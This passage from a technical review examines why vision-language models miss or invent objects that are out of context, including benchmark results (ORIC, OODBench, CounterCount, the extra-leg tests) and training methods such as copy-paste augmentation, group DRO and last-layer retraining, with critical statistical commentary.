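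The one-point difference between Qwen3-VL-8B and GPT-5 means little because the margin of error with 2,000 questions is nearly two points either way. GPT-5 also selected the unlikely objects based on its own predictions, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

Li and colleagues also asked about random objects to find out how much the choice of objects mattered. GPT-5 found 81.5% of random objects that were present, compared with 71.9% of unlikely ones. It correctly said that 96.1% of random absent objects were absent, compared with 84.5% of likely ones. GPT-5 therefore missed almost a fifth of the present objects even when they were chosen at random, and choosing unlikely ones raised the miss rate by about ten percentage points. Asking about likely absent objects raised its rate of false reports more sharply, from about 4% to 16%.

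### The same photographs with different questions

Before building the full test, Li and colleagues ran a pilot that gave a much more dramatic result. They took 50 questions from POPE, an earlier test on identifying the objects in COCO photographs, and changed the object in each question while keeping the photograph and the correct answer the same. For a photograph of a baseball field, for example, they asked about a vehicle instead of a bat.

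The four models tested had macro F1 scores between 96 and 100 on the original questions and between 58 and 61 on the new ones. Random guessing would give about 50.

A drop this large is unlikely to be chance, even with 50 questions, but the margin of error on the lower scores is about 14 points either way. The researchers also chose the new objects by hand, and the models did far better on the 2,000 automatically generated questions. Two of the reported F1 scores are higher than the corresponding accuracy, which is impossible for a balanced set of questions, so at least some of the paper's figures are wrong.

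Li and colleagues argue that the fall can't come from visual difficulty, because the photographs were identical. But the objects were different, and they weren't matched in the pilot for size, sharpness or completeness. A vehicle behind a baseball field may be smaller, blurrier or less complete than the bat in a player's hands.

### How much object size explains

The full test has a similar problem, since it takes its present objects from the smaller half of each photograph's list. Small objects make up 45% of the objects in ORIC and large ones 14%, compared with 28% and 37% in POPE. Li and colleagues therefore compared the share of present objects that models found within each size group:

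| Model and test | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, POPE | 78.2% | 88.5% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5, ORIC | 67.9% | 71.7% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, POPE | 80.0% | 89.7% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, ORIC | 70.0% | 77.7% | 85.2% |

Both GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL-8B found a smaller share of the objects in ORIC than in POPE at every object size, so the mix of sizes can't explain the whole difference. If POPE had ORIC's mix of sizes, GPT-5's recall on POPE would fall from about 88% to 85%. Its recall on ORIC is about 72%, so the mix accounts for roughly 3 of the 16 points between the two tests. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it accounts for about 3 of 14 points.

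This is only a partial correction. The largest "medium" object covers 16 times the area of the smallest, so ORIC's objects could still be smaller than POPE's within each group. The table also doesn't account for how well lit the objects are or how much of each is hidden.

### When the scene outweighs the object

Li and colleagues explain the errors as a conflict between the evidence from an object's own pixels and the evidence from the scene around it. When the pixels give only weak evidence, the model's answer depends on what is likely in that scene. It then misses a train in an office and reports a ball on an empty baseball field. They also cite a theory that training pushes models towards such answers when it rewards lucky guesses but never admissions of uncertainty.

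It is sensible to rely on the scene when an object is hard to make out, as with the blurred animal on grass. Some errors in ORIC may be reasonable in the same way, since the test deliberately collects cases in which a normally reliable expectation is wrong. A large, clear train should be enough evidence to overcome the expectation, but GPT-5 missed a prominent train in an office in the paper's opening example. It also missed 16% of the large objects in ORIC, compared with 6% in POPE.

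If weak evidence from the object were the whole explanation, the difference between the two tests should shrink as objects get larger. It fell from 19 points for small objects to 10 for large ones with InternVL3-9B, but was about 10 points for both sizes with GPT-5. A more direct test would place the same object in a likely scene and an unlikely one, then gradually enlarge or sharpen it in both.

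Li and colleagues also looked at questions that a model got wrong under all four wordings they tried. Across three models, they attributed 71 of these failures to the overall scene, 51 to objects that usually occur together, and 28 to a set with one member missing, such as a place setting without a fork. About half of the questions they had checked by hand involved the overall scene, so its share of the failures is no larger than expected, although they conclude that overall scenes are the greatest challenge. Incomplete sets may be harder, since they made up 11% of the checked questions and 19% of the failures.

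### Reasoning and extra training

Asking Qwen3-VL-8B to think step by step did not help. Its macro F1 fell from 79.55 to 78.46 because it found about the same share of present objects but more often reported objects that were absent.

Further training did help. Li and colleagues made 600 new questions from COCO's training photographs and used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of showing it answers to copy. For each question, the model wrote eight responses, each with its reasoning and a final "yes" or "no". A response earned one point for the right answer and one for the right format. The training then compared each response with the other seven:

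$$\hat r_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose all eight responses have the right format and six have the right answer. Six then earn 2 points and two earn 1 point, so the mean is 1.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct response gets a value of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73, and training makes the correct responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are correct, every value is zero and the question has no effect. Training therefore concentrates on questions the model sometimes gets wrong.

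After training, macro F1 on ORIC rose to 82.79, with most of the gain coming from absent objects. The model correctly rejected 89.8% of these, up from 84.7%, but found only 75.9% of the out-of-place objects that were present, up from 74.6%. This training would therefore have made little difference for a robot or a car that has to notice something unexpected.

The study also doesn't show that the unusual questions caused the improvement, because it doesn't compare them with training on 600 ordinary questions. It also used 200 questions from each of two other tests. The score rose from 87.5 to 90.5 on AMBER, which covers objects and their attributes and relations, and barely changed on HallusionBench, which uses illusions and figures.

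### OODBench and the choice of hard cases

Lin and colleagues built a much larger test, OODBench, with about 40,000 yes-or-no questions. They count an object as OOD if it has little to do with the picture's main subject (perhaps an umbrella at the edge of a football photograph) or appears in an unusual form (perhaps a crushed car).

To find such objects automatically, they start from pointwise mutual information:

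$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,c)=\ln\frac{p(x,c)}{p(x)\,p(c)}$$

This measures, on a log scale, how much more often image $x$ and description $c$ go together than they would by chance. Suppose "umbrella" fits 1% of all images. If it fits 20% of images like this one, the value is ln 20, or 3.0. If it fits only 0.1% of them, the value is −2.3.

Nobody can calculate these probabilities directly for photographs, but the researchers show that the matching score of an ideally trained CLIP-type model would increase with this quantity. They therefore ran several such models and looked for labelled objects with anomalous scores or rankings. They used the objects that all the models flagged to build a hard set of about 18,000 questions, and those that only some flagged to build an easier set of about 22,000. People then checked the selection. The questions cover whether an object is present, how many there are,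 and what follows logically from the picture.

Lin and colleagues report that ten leading vision-language models did notably worse on these objects than on ordinary ones, even though the categories were common. They take this as evidence that the models handle out-of-distribution objects badly.

The argument is partly circular. Many vision-language models process pictures with a CLIP-type image network, so objects that CLIP-type models match poorly should be hard for them almost by construction. The selection also doesn't separate the possible causes of a low score. The umbrella may score low because it is unrelated to the football match, or because it is tiny, blurred or half hidden.

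The selection is only partly circular, because the researchers didn't select the tested models' own mistakes. They also argue that the selected data overlap very little in meaning with open models' training data, and that open and closed models lose accuracy in similar ways. But any set of hard pictures would produce similar losses in both. A fairer comparison would pair each flagged object with an unflagged one of the same category, size and visibility.

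ORIC partly avoids this problem. GPT-5 selected the present objects from their names alone, so it couldn't favour objects that were hard to see, although the rule about size still could. The problem is more likely to affect the absent objects, because CLIP selected them for their resemblance to the scene.

### Animals with an extra leg

An object can be the context for its parts. A fifth leg on a dog is out of place in much the same way as a train in an office, and the rest of the picture is still familiar.

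In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures of 91 animals with an extra leg (23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals). They checked the pictures by hand, then asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, how many legs each animal had. The average accuracy was 2.1%. The best model, GPT-4.1, reached 9.5%, and two got every picture wrong.

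The researchers ran six similar tasks with altered logos, flags, chess pieces, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. Over all seven tasks, the five models averaged 17.05% accuracy, and 75.7% of their answers matched the familiar version, such as answering "three" when asked to count the stripes on an Adidas logo that had four. All five models were right every time on unaltered pictures.

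In the grid task, the misleading expectation came from the picture itself rather than from general knowledge about the world. The number of shapes in each cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell, and the models had to count the shapes in that cell. They were right 22% of the time, and 43% of their answers fit the pattern of the surrounding cells.

Removing the background, including the rest of the grid in this task, raised average accuracy over the seven tasks from 17.05% to 38.14%. This is good evidence that the surroundings cause many of the errors, though removing them also makes the object easier to locate.

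The models' image networks probably detect the legs even when the models fail. Vo and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the output of image networks, and it was 95% accurate on the leg task. The five main models are closed, so this test can only have used networks from open models. As with CLIP's vectors for coloured shapes, the information about the legs seems to reach a late stage without determining the answer.

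Some of the seven tasks are also hard for people, whose accuracy under time pressure ranged from about 45% to 96%. The 17% average therefore covers both obvious and subtle changes. Vo and colleagues found similarly poor results with the newer GPT-5 and Grok-4.

### CounterCount and the models of mid-2026

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test in which counting itself should be easy. It has 554 pairs of generated pictures. One picture in each pair is normal, and the other changes the number of one part, usually to another small number, such as a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. Viewpoint, lighting and background stay the same.

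Sixteen models chose among four possible numbers for each picture. Their average accuracy was 91.6% on normal pictures and 49.5% on altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but these figures are based on a majority vote of 25 people per picture, so they don't show individual mistakes.

When the models were wrong about an altered picture, they gave the usual number 77% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would produce it 33% of the time, so the models were not just miscounting. They were more likely to give the usual number when a part was missing (64% to 67% of answers) than when there were extra parts (22% to 36%).

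CounterCount includes many changes that are easier to notice than extra legs, such as a giraffe with five heads, so its higher average accuracy (49.5%, compared with 2.1% for extra legs) doesn't show that models improved between the two studies. Accuracy on CounterCount was 82% for altered houses and 20% for altered insects and other crawling creatures.

CounterCount tests the newest models of any of these studies. Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 96.9% on normal pictures and 47.5% on altered ones. It and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, from July 2026, did worse on altered pictures than the best open model, Gemma-4-31B, which scored 64.6%. Both closed models ran with reasoning switched off, so they may usually do better.

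Alzahrani and colleagues tried several ways of making models rely more on the picture:

| Change | Models | Gain on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Blur everything except the parts to count | 16 | 4.3 points |
| Warn that counts may be unrealistic | 16 | 4.3 points |
| Switch on reasoning | 4 | 3.8 points |
| Increase attention to the relevant patches | 14 | 3.3 points |

Each of these recovers only about a tenth of the 42-point gap between normal and altered pictures. The gain from attention is also an upper limit, because the researchers tried 12 settings for each model and reported the best. That gain partly fits the second-look hypothesis because it came from directing the model to a region, but people had marked that region in advance.

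Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the name doesn't trigger the usual answer. Recognising the parrot in the picture is the more likely cause.

### Inferring the scene from one object

If a scene changes what a model reports about an object, the reverse may also be true. In *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) cut 2,392 objects out of photographs, placed each on a grey background, and asked two models which of eight scenes it came from, such as a bathroom, kitchen, forest or coast.

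| Task | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InternVL3.5-14B | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene, from the whole photograph | 96.2% | 97.0% | 12.5% |
| Scene, from one object | 58.6% | 53.4% | 12.5% |
| Indoors or outdoors, from one object | 93.8% | 85.0% | 50% |

Many of the wrong answers were plausible. When the researchers counted as correct any scene in which that kind of object occurred in their dataset, accuracy from one object rose to about 85% for both models.

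The models did best with objects that occur mostly in one kind of scene. An increase of one standard deviation in this exclusiveness roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer. The models also did better with frequent objects and large ones. Size mattered most for telling indoors from outdoors, where an increase of one standard deviation in size multiplied the odds by about six for LLaVA and three for InternVL.

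The models sometimes inferred the right scene without naming the object correctly. LLaVA chose the right scene for 65.6% of the objects it identified and 41.8% of those it didn't. For InternVL, the figures were 60.4% and 31.0%. Some features of an object therefore seem to count as evidence for a scene even when the model misnames the object.

Removing the background raised LLaVA's accuracy at naming the object from 62% to 71% but lowered InternVL's from 91% to 76%. Vilas and colleagues suggest that the background distracts LLaVA and helps InternVL. But the question about the whole photograph didn't specify which object to name, and the wrong options were objects typical of other scenes. A model could often answer correctly by recognising a kitchen, for example, and choosing the only kitchen object on the list, so InternVL's 91% may partly measure scene recognition.

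These results suggest another way an added elephant could cause errors about other objects in a living room. Its features could count as evidence for an outdoor scene, which would make a cup or a book less likely and a rock more likely. Vilas and colleagues didn't test objects in the wrong scene, and ORIC uses unedited photographs. Researchers could test this idea by asking a model about the scene and the cup before and after pasting in the elephant, and checking whether the two answers change together.

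## Training methods that reduce the failures

Training on more varied photographs helps mainly with the kinds of variation they contain. Developers can also edit their existing photographs, change the loss, retrain the network's last layer, or alter the images given to the trained model. Most of these methods work only if someone already knows which cue is misleading.

### Editing the training pictures

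Training photographs may not include an elephant in a living room, but anyone with outlined objects can make such a picture. In *Simple Copy-Paste is a Strong Data Augmentation Method for Instance Segmentation*, Ghiasi, Cui and colleagues (2020) used pictures made this way to train detectors that also outline each object. Their program takes two random training photographs, resizes them, and pastes some of the objects from one into the other. It then deletes the labels of completely hidden objects and trims the outlines of partly hidden ones. It pastes objects without regard to context, so giraffes can appear among soccer players at the wrong scale. Rosenfeld and colleagues made their test pictures in much the same way, from the same dataset.

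Across seven detectors, copy-paste raised average precision on COCO by a mean of 1.3 points for boxes and 0.8 for outlines. With only a tenth of the training photographs, the gain for boxes was 4.8 points. The method doesn't slow down the finished detector, but it needs object outlines, which took COCO's workers about 22 hours per 1,000.

*On the Importance of Visual Context for Data Augmentation in Scene Understanding* (2018), by contrast, reports that random pasting did not improve object detection. It suggests unsuitable surroundings, mismatched lighting and blending errors as possible reasons. Ghiasi and colleagues, however, found that smoothing the pasted edges made little difference. Their gains grew with longer training, which may explain part of the disagreement, although they also saw gains with a typical amount of training.

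Copy-paste probably makes a detector more stable when an unexpected object appears. If training pastes an elephant beside a cup, the cup keeps its label, so the loss penalises a detector that stops finding the cup. These results don't confirm the effect, because the higher accuracy on ordinary photographs could also come from seeing each object more often and at more sizes.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the same detector trained with and without copy-paste that measures how often a transplanted object changes its other detections. The test would also need to include objects without cut edges, since training on cut-outs might make a detector robust only to objects pasted that way.

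Instead of adding objects, Singla and colleagues damaged everything except the object:

$$x^*=x+z\odot(1-c)$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $z$ is random noise, and $c$ is 1 for pixels that show a core feature and 0 elsewhere, so the noise changes only the surroundings. Stronger noise leaves less context for the network to use. The researchers combined this noise with a penalty on the network's sensitivity to pixels outside the core regions. Accuracy rose by 12 points on pictures with noisy surroundings and by 0.58 points on ordinary photographs. Training on random backgrounds or on Stylized-ImageNet alone lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by more than ten points.

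The 12 points probably overstate the benefit for real scenes, because the test used the same kind of damage as the training. The method also requires the locations of the core features. Singla and colleagues used a network's feature maps to produce more than a million approximate masks for the features that online workers had judged, and had workers check samples of the masks.

### Minimising the largest group loss

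Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a rare kind of picture has little influence on it. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and group $g$ contains $n_g$ training pictures. Suppose 95% of the cows in a training set stand on grass and 5% on sand, and training has to choose between two models:

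| | Loss on grass | Loss on sand | Average loss | Largest group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.05 | 1.50 | 0.12 | 1.50 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.40 |

Ordinary training prefers model A, although a loss of 1.50 corresponds to a probability of only 22% for "cow". Group DRO prefers model B.

The algorithm gives each group a weight. It repeatedly multiplies each weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the group's current loss and $\eta$ is a step size, and then rescales the weights to add up to one. If the two groups start with equal weights and $\eta$ is 1, model A's losses would change the weights to 19% for grass and 81% for sand. The next updates to the network would depend mostly on the cows on sand.

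Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds, the set of cut-out birds on land or water, to test this method. Of the 4,795 training pictures, only 56 show a waterbird on land and 184 a landbird on water. These are the results for a ResNet-50, in percent:

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
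| Ordinary | 97.0 | 63.7 |
| Every group sampled equally often | 95.1 | 88.0 |
| Group DRO | 93.5 | 91.4 |

Equal sampling, which shows the network the rare groups more often, accounted for 24.3 of the 27.7 points gained. The remaining 3.4 points are about twice the standard error of the difference, so the advantage of group DRO over equal sampling is less certain. Average accuracy on pictures with the usual mix of backgrounds fell by 3.5 points.

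Group DRO can fail if the network memorises its training pictures. Once the network classifies all of them correctly with high confidence, every group's loss is close to zero, and the method has nothing left to correct. This happened on a dataset of celebrity faces in which gender predicted hair colour. With the usual settings, ordinary training and group DRO both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. A much stronger penalty on large weights prevented memorisation, and group DRO then reached 86.7%, while ordinary training fell to 37.8%.

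The method also needs a group label for every training picture. Sagawa and colleagues had these labels for Waterbirds because they had chosen the backgrounds themselves. For ordinary photographs, someone would first have to suspect that the classifier relies on the background, and then label the background in each picture.

### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO changes the whole network, but Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that retraining only the last layer can be enough. They trained a network in the ordinary way, then replaced its last layer with a new one trained on a small set of pictures with equal numbers from each group. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, and average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

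The last layer only sets the weight of each feature. In the earlier cow and camel example, the best rule gave shape a weight of 1 and the background a weight of 4. If both animals are equally common on grass and sand, the background doesn't help tell them apart, so its best weight is zero. Setting it to zero raises accuracy on such pictures from 53.9% to 84.1%, without changing how the network measures shape.

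Retraining the last layer can work only if the earlier layers already compute useful features of the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by testing ordinarily trained networks on birds against plain grey. The table shows worst-group accuracy:

| Training pictures | Test with backgrounds | Test on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches the bird | 38.4% | 94.0% |
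| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network that had never seen a mismatched background recognised birds on grey almost as well as one trained only on birds on grey. It had the features it needed but gave too much weight to the background. A picture's logits were also close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone, as in the averaging example with the cup and the elephant.

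All these networks had trained on ImageNet first, so they may have learned their bird features there. To test networks without ImageNet training, Kirichenko and colleagues used pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with a digit above a car or truck. When the digit matched the vehicle in 95% or 99% of training pictures, a new last layer could separate cars from trucks almost as well as a network trained on the vehicles alone, but its accuracy was not high when the digit always matched. A few exceptions in the training data may be necessary for a network to learn a complex feature when a much simpler one is available.

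The preference for texture was harder to correct. When an image's shape and texture indicated different classes, a ResNet-50 decided by shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on Stylized-ImageNet raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on that dataset gave 81.4%. Retraining the last layer also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet from 76.0% to 65.1%. Much of the preference for texture therefore seems to lie in the features that the earlier layers compute.

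Training a new last layer on 1.2 million pictures takes minutes on one graphics processor once the earlier layers have processed them. The method needs group labels only for the small balanced set. A follow-up method by Qiu and colleagues (2023) doesn't need a balanced set, because it gives extra weight to held-out training pictures with a high loss. Rubinstein and colleagues list the follow-up method's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as 90.4%.

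### Cutting out the object first

A program can also remove the surroundings before the classifier sees the picture. This requires no list of misleading cues, but the program has to know which object to keep. Rubinstein and colleagues, who gave CLIP enlarged objects on grey, chose the object to classify in two ways. One used five CLIP models and kept the object with the least uncertain predictions. The other kept the object for which the correct label got the highest probability, which is possible only when the answer is already known. The table shows accuracy in percent, for the worst group where marked:

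| Test set | Whole picture | Object chosen by certainty | Object chosen using the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (worst group) | 83.6 | 86.8 | 96.0 |
| UrbanCars (worst group) | 87.2 | 95.2 | 100.0 |
| ImageNet-9, random backgrounds | 91.9 | 88.6 | 95.2 |

The last column estimates what the method could achieve if it always found the right object. Without the label, the gain on Waterbirds was only 3.2 points, and accuracy on ImageNet-9 fell. Choosing the object by one CLIP model's confidence lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 78.6%, since the model can assign high confidence to the wrong object.

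The same experiment helps to explain CounterAnimal. This CLIP model was 15.0 points more accurate on the easy photographs than on the hard ones. Without backgrounds, the gap was still 8.5 points, so more than half of it seems to have causes other than the background.

Sometimes the background is needed. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, therefore classified both the whole picture and crops of the objects in it. A detector gives each crop a score $w_k$ for how much it looks like a complete object, and the classifier gives its label a confidence $p_k$. The method picks the crop with the largest product and uses its label if

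$$w_k\,p_k>w_1\,p_{\text{full}}$$

where $w_1$ is the highest object score and $p_{\text{full}}$ is the confidence for the whole picture. Otherwise it uses the label for the whole picture.

If the chosen crop has the highest object score, the method compares CLIP's answers for the crop and the whole picture and uses the more confident one. In one of the paper's examples, CLIP labelled the whole picture "tennis ball" with 89% confidence and a crop of the object "apple" with 99%, and "apple" was correct. In another, it labelled the crop "plug" with 46% confidence and the whole picture "car" with 80%, and "car" was correct.

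These are the results for SigLIP2, in percent:

| Test set | Whole picture | Object only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.1 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 60.9 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| ObjectNet | 60.7 | 59.4 | 64.0 |
| CounterAnimal, hard group | 82.4 | 83.0 | 84.3 |

Using the object alone lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 5 points. Combining the predictions from the object and the whole picture did at least slightly better than using the whole picture alone on all four datasets, though Janouskova and colleagues acknowledge that part of this gain may come simply from combining two predictions.

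The background mattered for fungi, whose species often grow in particular surroundings. Cropping lowered the accuracy of BioCLIP, a model for biological images, from 18.6% to 13.6%. Inaccurate crops may explain some of that loss, because fungi were harder to locate in the images.

Enlarging the object can also help, whatever the background. Cropping to the object raised a convolutional network's accuracy on ObjectNet from 25.7% to 39.3%, but cropping to the centre of the picture raised it to 37.5%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on finding the object. Finding the object mattered much more on ImageNet-A, where cropping to it raised the same network's accuracy from 10.4% to 30.0%, while a centre crop raised it only to 13.8%.

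### More than one shortcut

Waterbirds has one known shortcut, but real photographs can have several. Li, Evtimov and colleagues found that correcting one shortcut can increase reliance on others, and they built UrbanCars to study this problem. A network has to tell urban cars from country cars. Each picture combines a car with a background and another object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object usually match the kind of car, so either can serve as a shortcut.

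One possible reason for this effect is that, under cross-entropy loss, pictures that a network already classifies with high confidence hardly affect training. If a method makes a street background uninformative and the probability of "urban" falls from 99% to 70%, each picture affects training thirty times as much. Training then pushes the network much harder to learn the fire hydrant as a cue.

Just Train Twice trains one network, then trains another with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. Its worst-group accuracy was 86.7% on Waterbirds, according to Kirichenko and colleagues, and 55.8% on UrbanCars, according to Rubinstein and colleagues. The second shortcut in UrbanCars may not explain the whole difference, because the datasets may also differ in difficulty. A method that Li, Evtimov and colleagues designed for several shortcuts reached 90.8% on UrbanCars.

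Group labels become less practical as the number of shortcuts grows. Two classes and two shortcuts, each present or absent, make eight groups. If each shortcut independently matches the label in 95% of pictures, both fail in only 0.25%, or about 12 pictures in a set the size of Waterbirds. Five shortcuts would make 64 groups, and a set that size would probably contain no picture in which all five failed. Cutting out the object avoids this problem for cues outside it, but not for its texture or writing on its surface.

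### Comparisons with well-tuned ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) found that ordinary training matched most of the special training methods they tested when they tuned every method with equal care. They built DomainBed to compare the methods on seven collections of images, each divided by source or style. A network trains on some divisions, such as photographs and paintings, and has to classify pictures from another, such as sketches.

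Published results on Waterbirds show how much the ordinary baseline can vary. All three studies below used a ResNet-50, and the figures are worst-group accuracies in percent:

| Study | Ordinary training | Special method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7 | 91.4 (group DRO) | 27.7 |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | 74.9 | 92.9 (new last layer) | 18.0 |
| Janouskova and colleagues | 88.5 | 92.1 (object only) | 3.6 |

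The special methods reached nearly the same accuracy, so most of the difference in gains comes from the baselines. Janouskova and colleagues used a corrected version of Waterbirds, which may be easier. But an earlier study that used the same version got only 80.8% from ordinary training, 7.7 points less than they did. A weak baseline can make a special method look better than it is.

Tuning can't explain all of the benefit, though. Sagawa and colleagues searched the same range of penalties and training lengths for ordinary training and group DRO, and the gap was still 27.7 points. Group DRO had the advantage of group labels, which may matter more than the algorithm. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a result in which ordinary training on a subset with groups of equal size reached 89.1% on Waterbirds. They also cite a 2022 study by Izmailov and colleagues, which found that features from ordinary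 training were about as good as those from specialised methods.

Janouskova and colleagues also compared methods on Spawrious, a set of generated pictures in which each breed of dog has its own type of background during training but not in the test. These are some of the accuracies for a ResNet-50:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, earlier result | 77.5% |
| Ordinary training, their own result | 80.9% |
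| Invariant risk minimisation | 75.5% |
| Group DRO | 80.6% |
| CORAL | 89.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 90.2% |
| Training and testing on crops of the dog | 96.4% |

Invariant risk minimisation trains a model to find features on which the same classifier works best in every training condition, and CORAL makes the statistics of the features similar across those conditions. Invariant risk minimisation and group DRO didn't beat the stronger baseline, but CORAL and Just Train Twice beat it by about 9 points. DomainBed's conclusion therefore doesn't hold for every method and dataset.

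These rankings are uncertain, because Janouskova and colleagues found that accuracy varied a lot between versions of a network saved during the same training run. The validation pictures had the same misleading backgrounds as the training pictures, and accuracy on them was close to the maximum, so the researchers couldn't use it to tell which version relied least on the background. The network trained on crops also benefited from a separate detector, which the researchers had prompted to find dogs in the training pictures.
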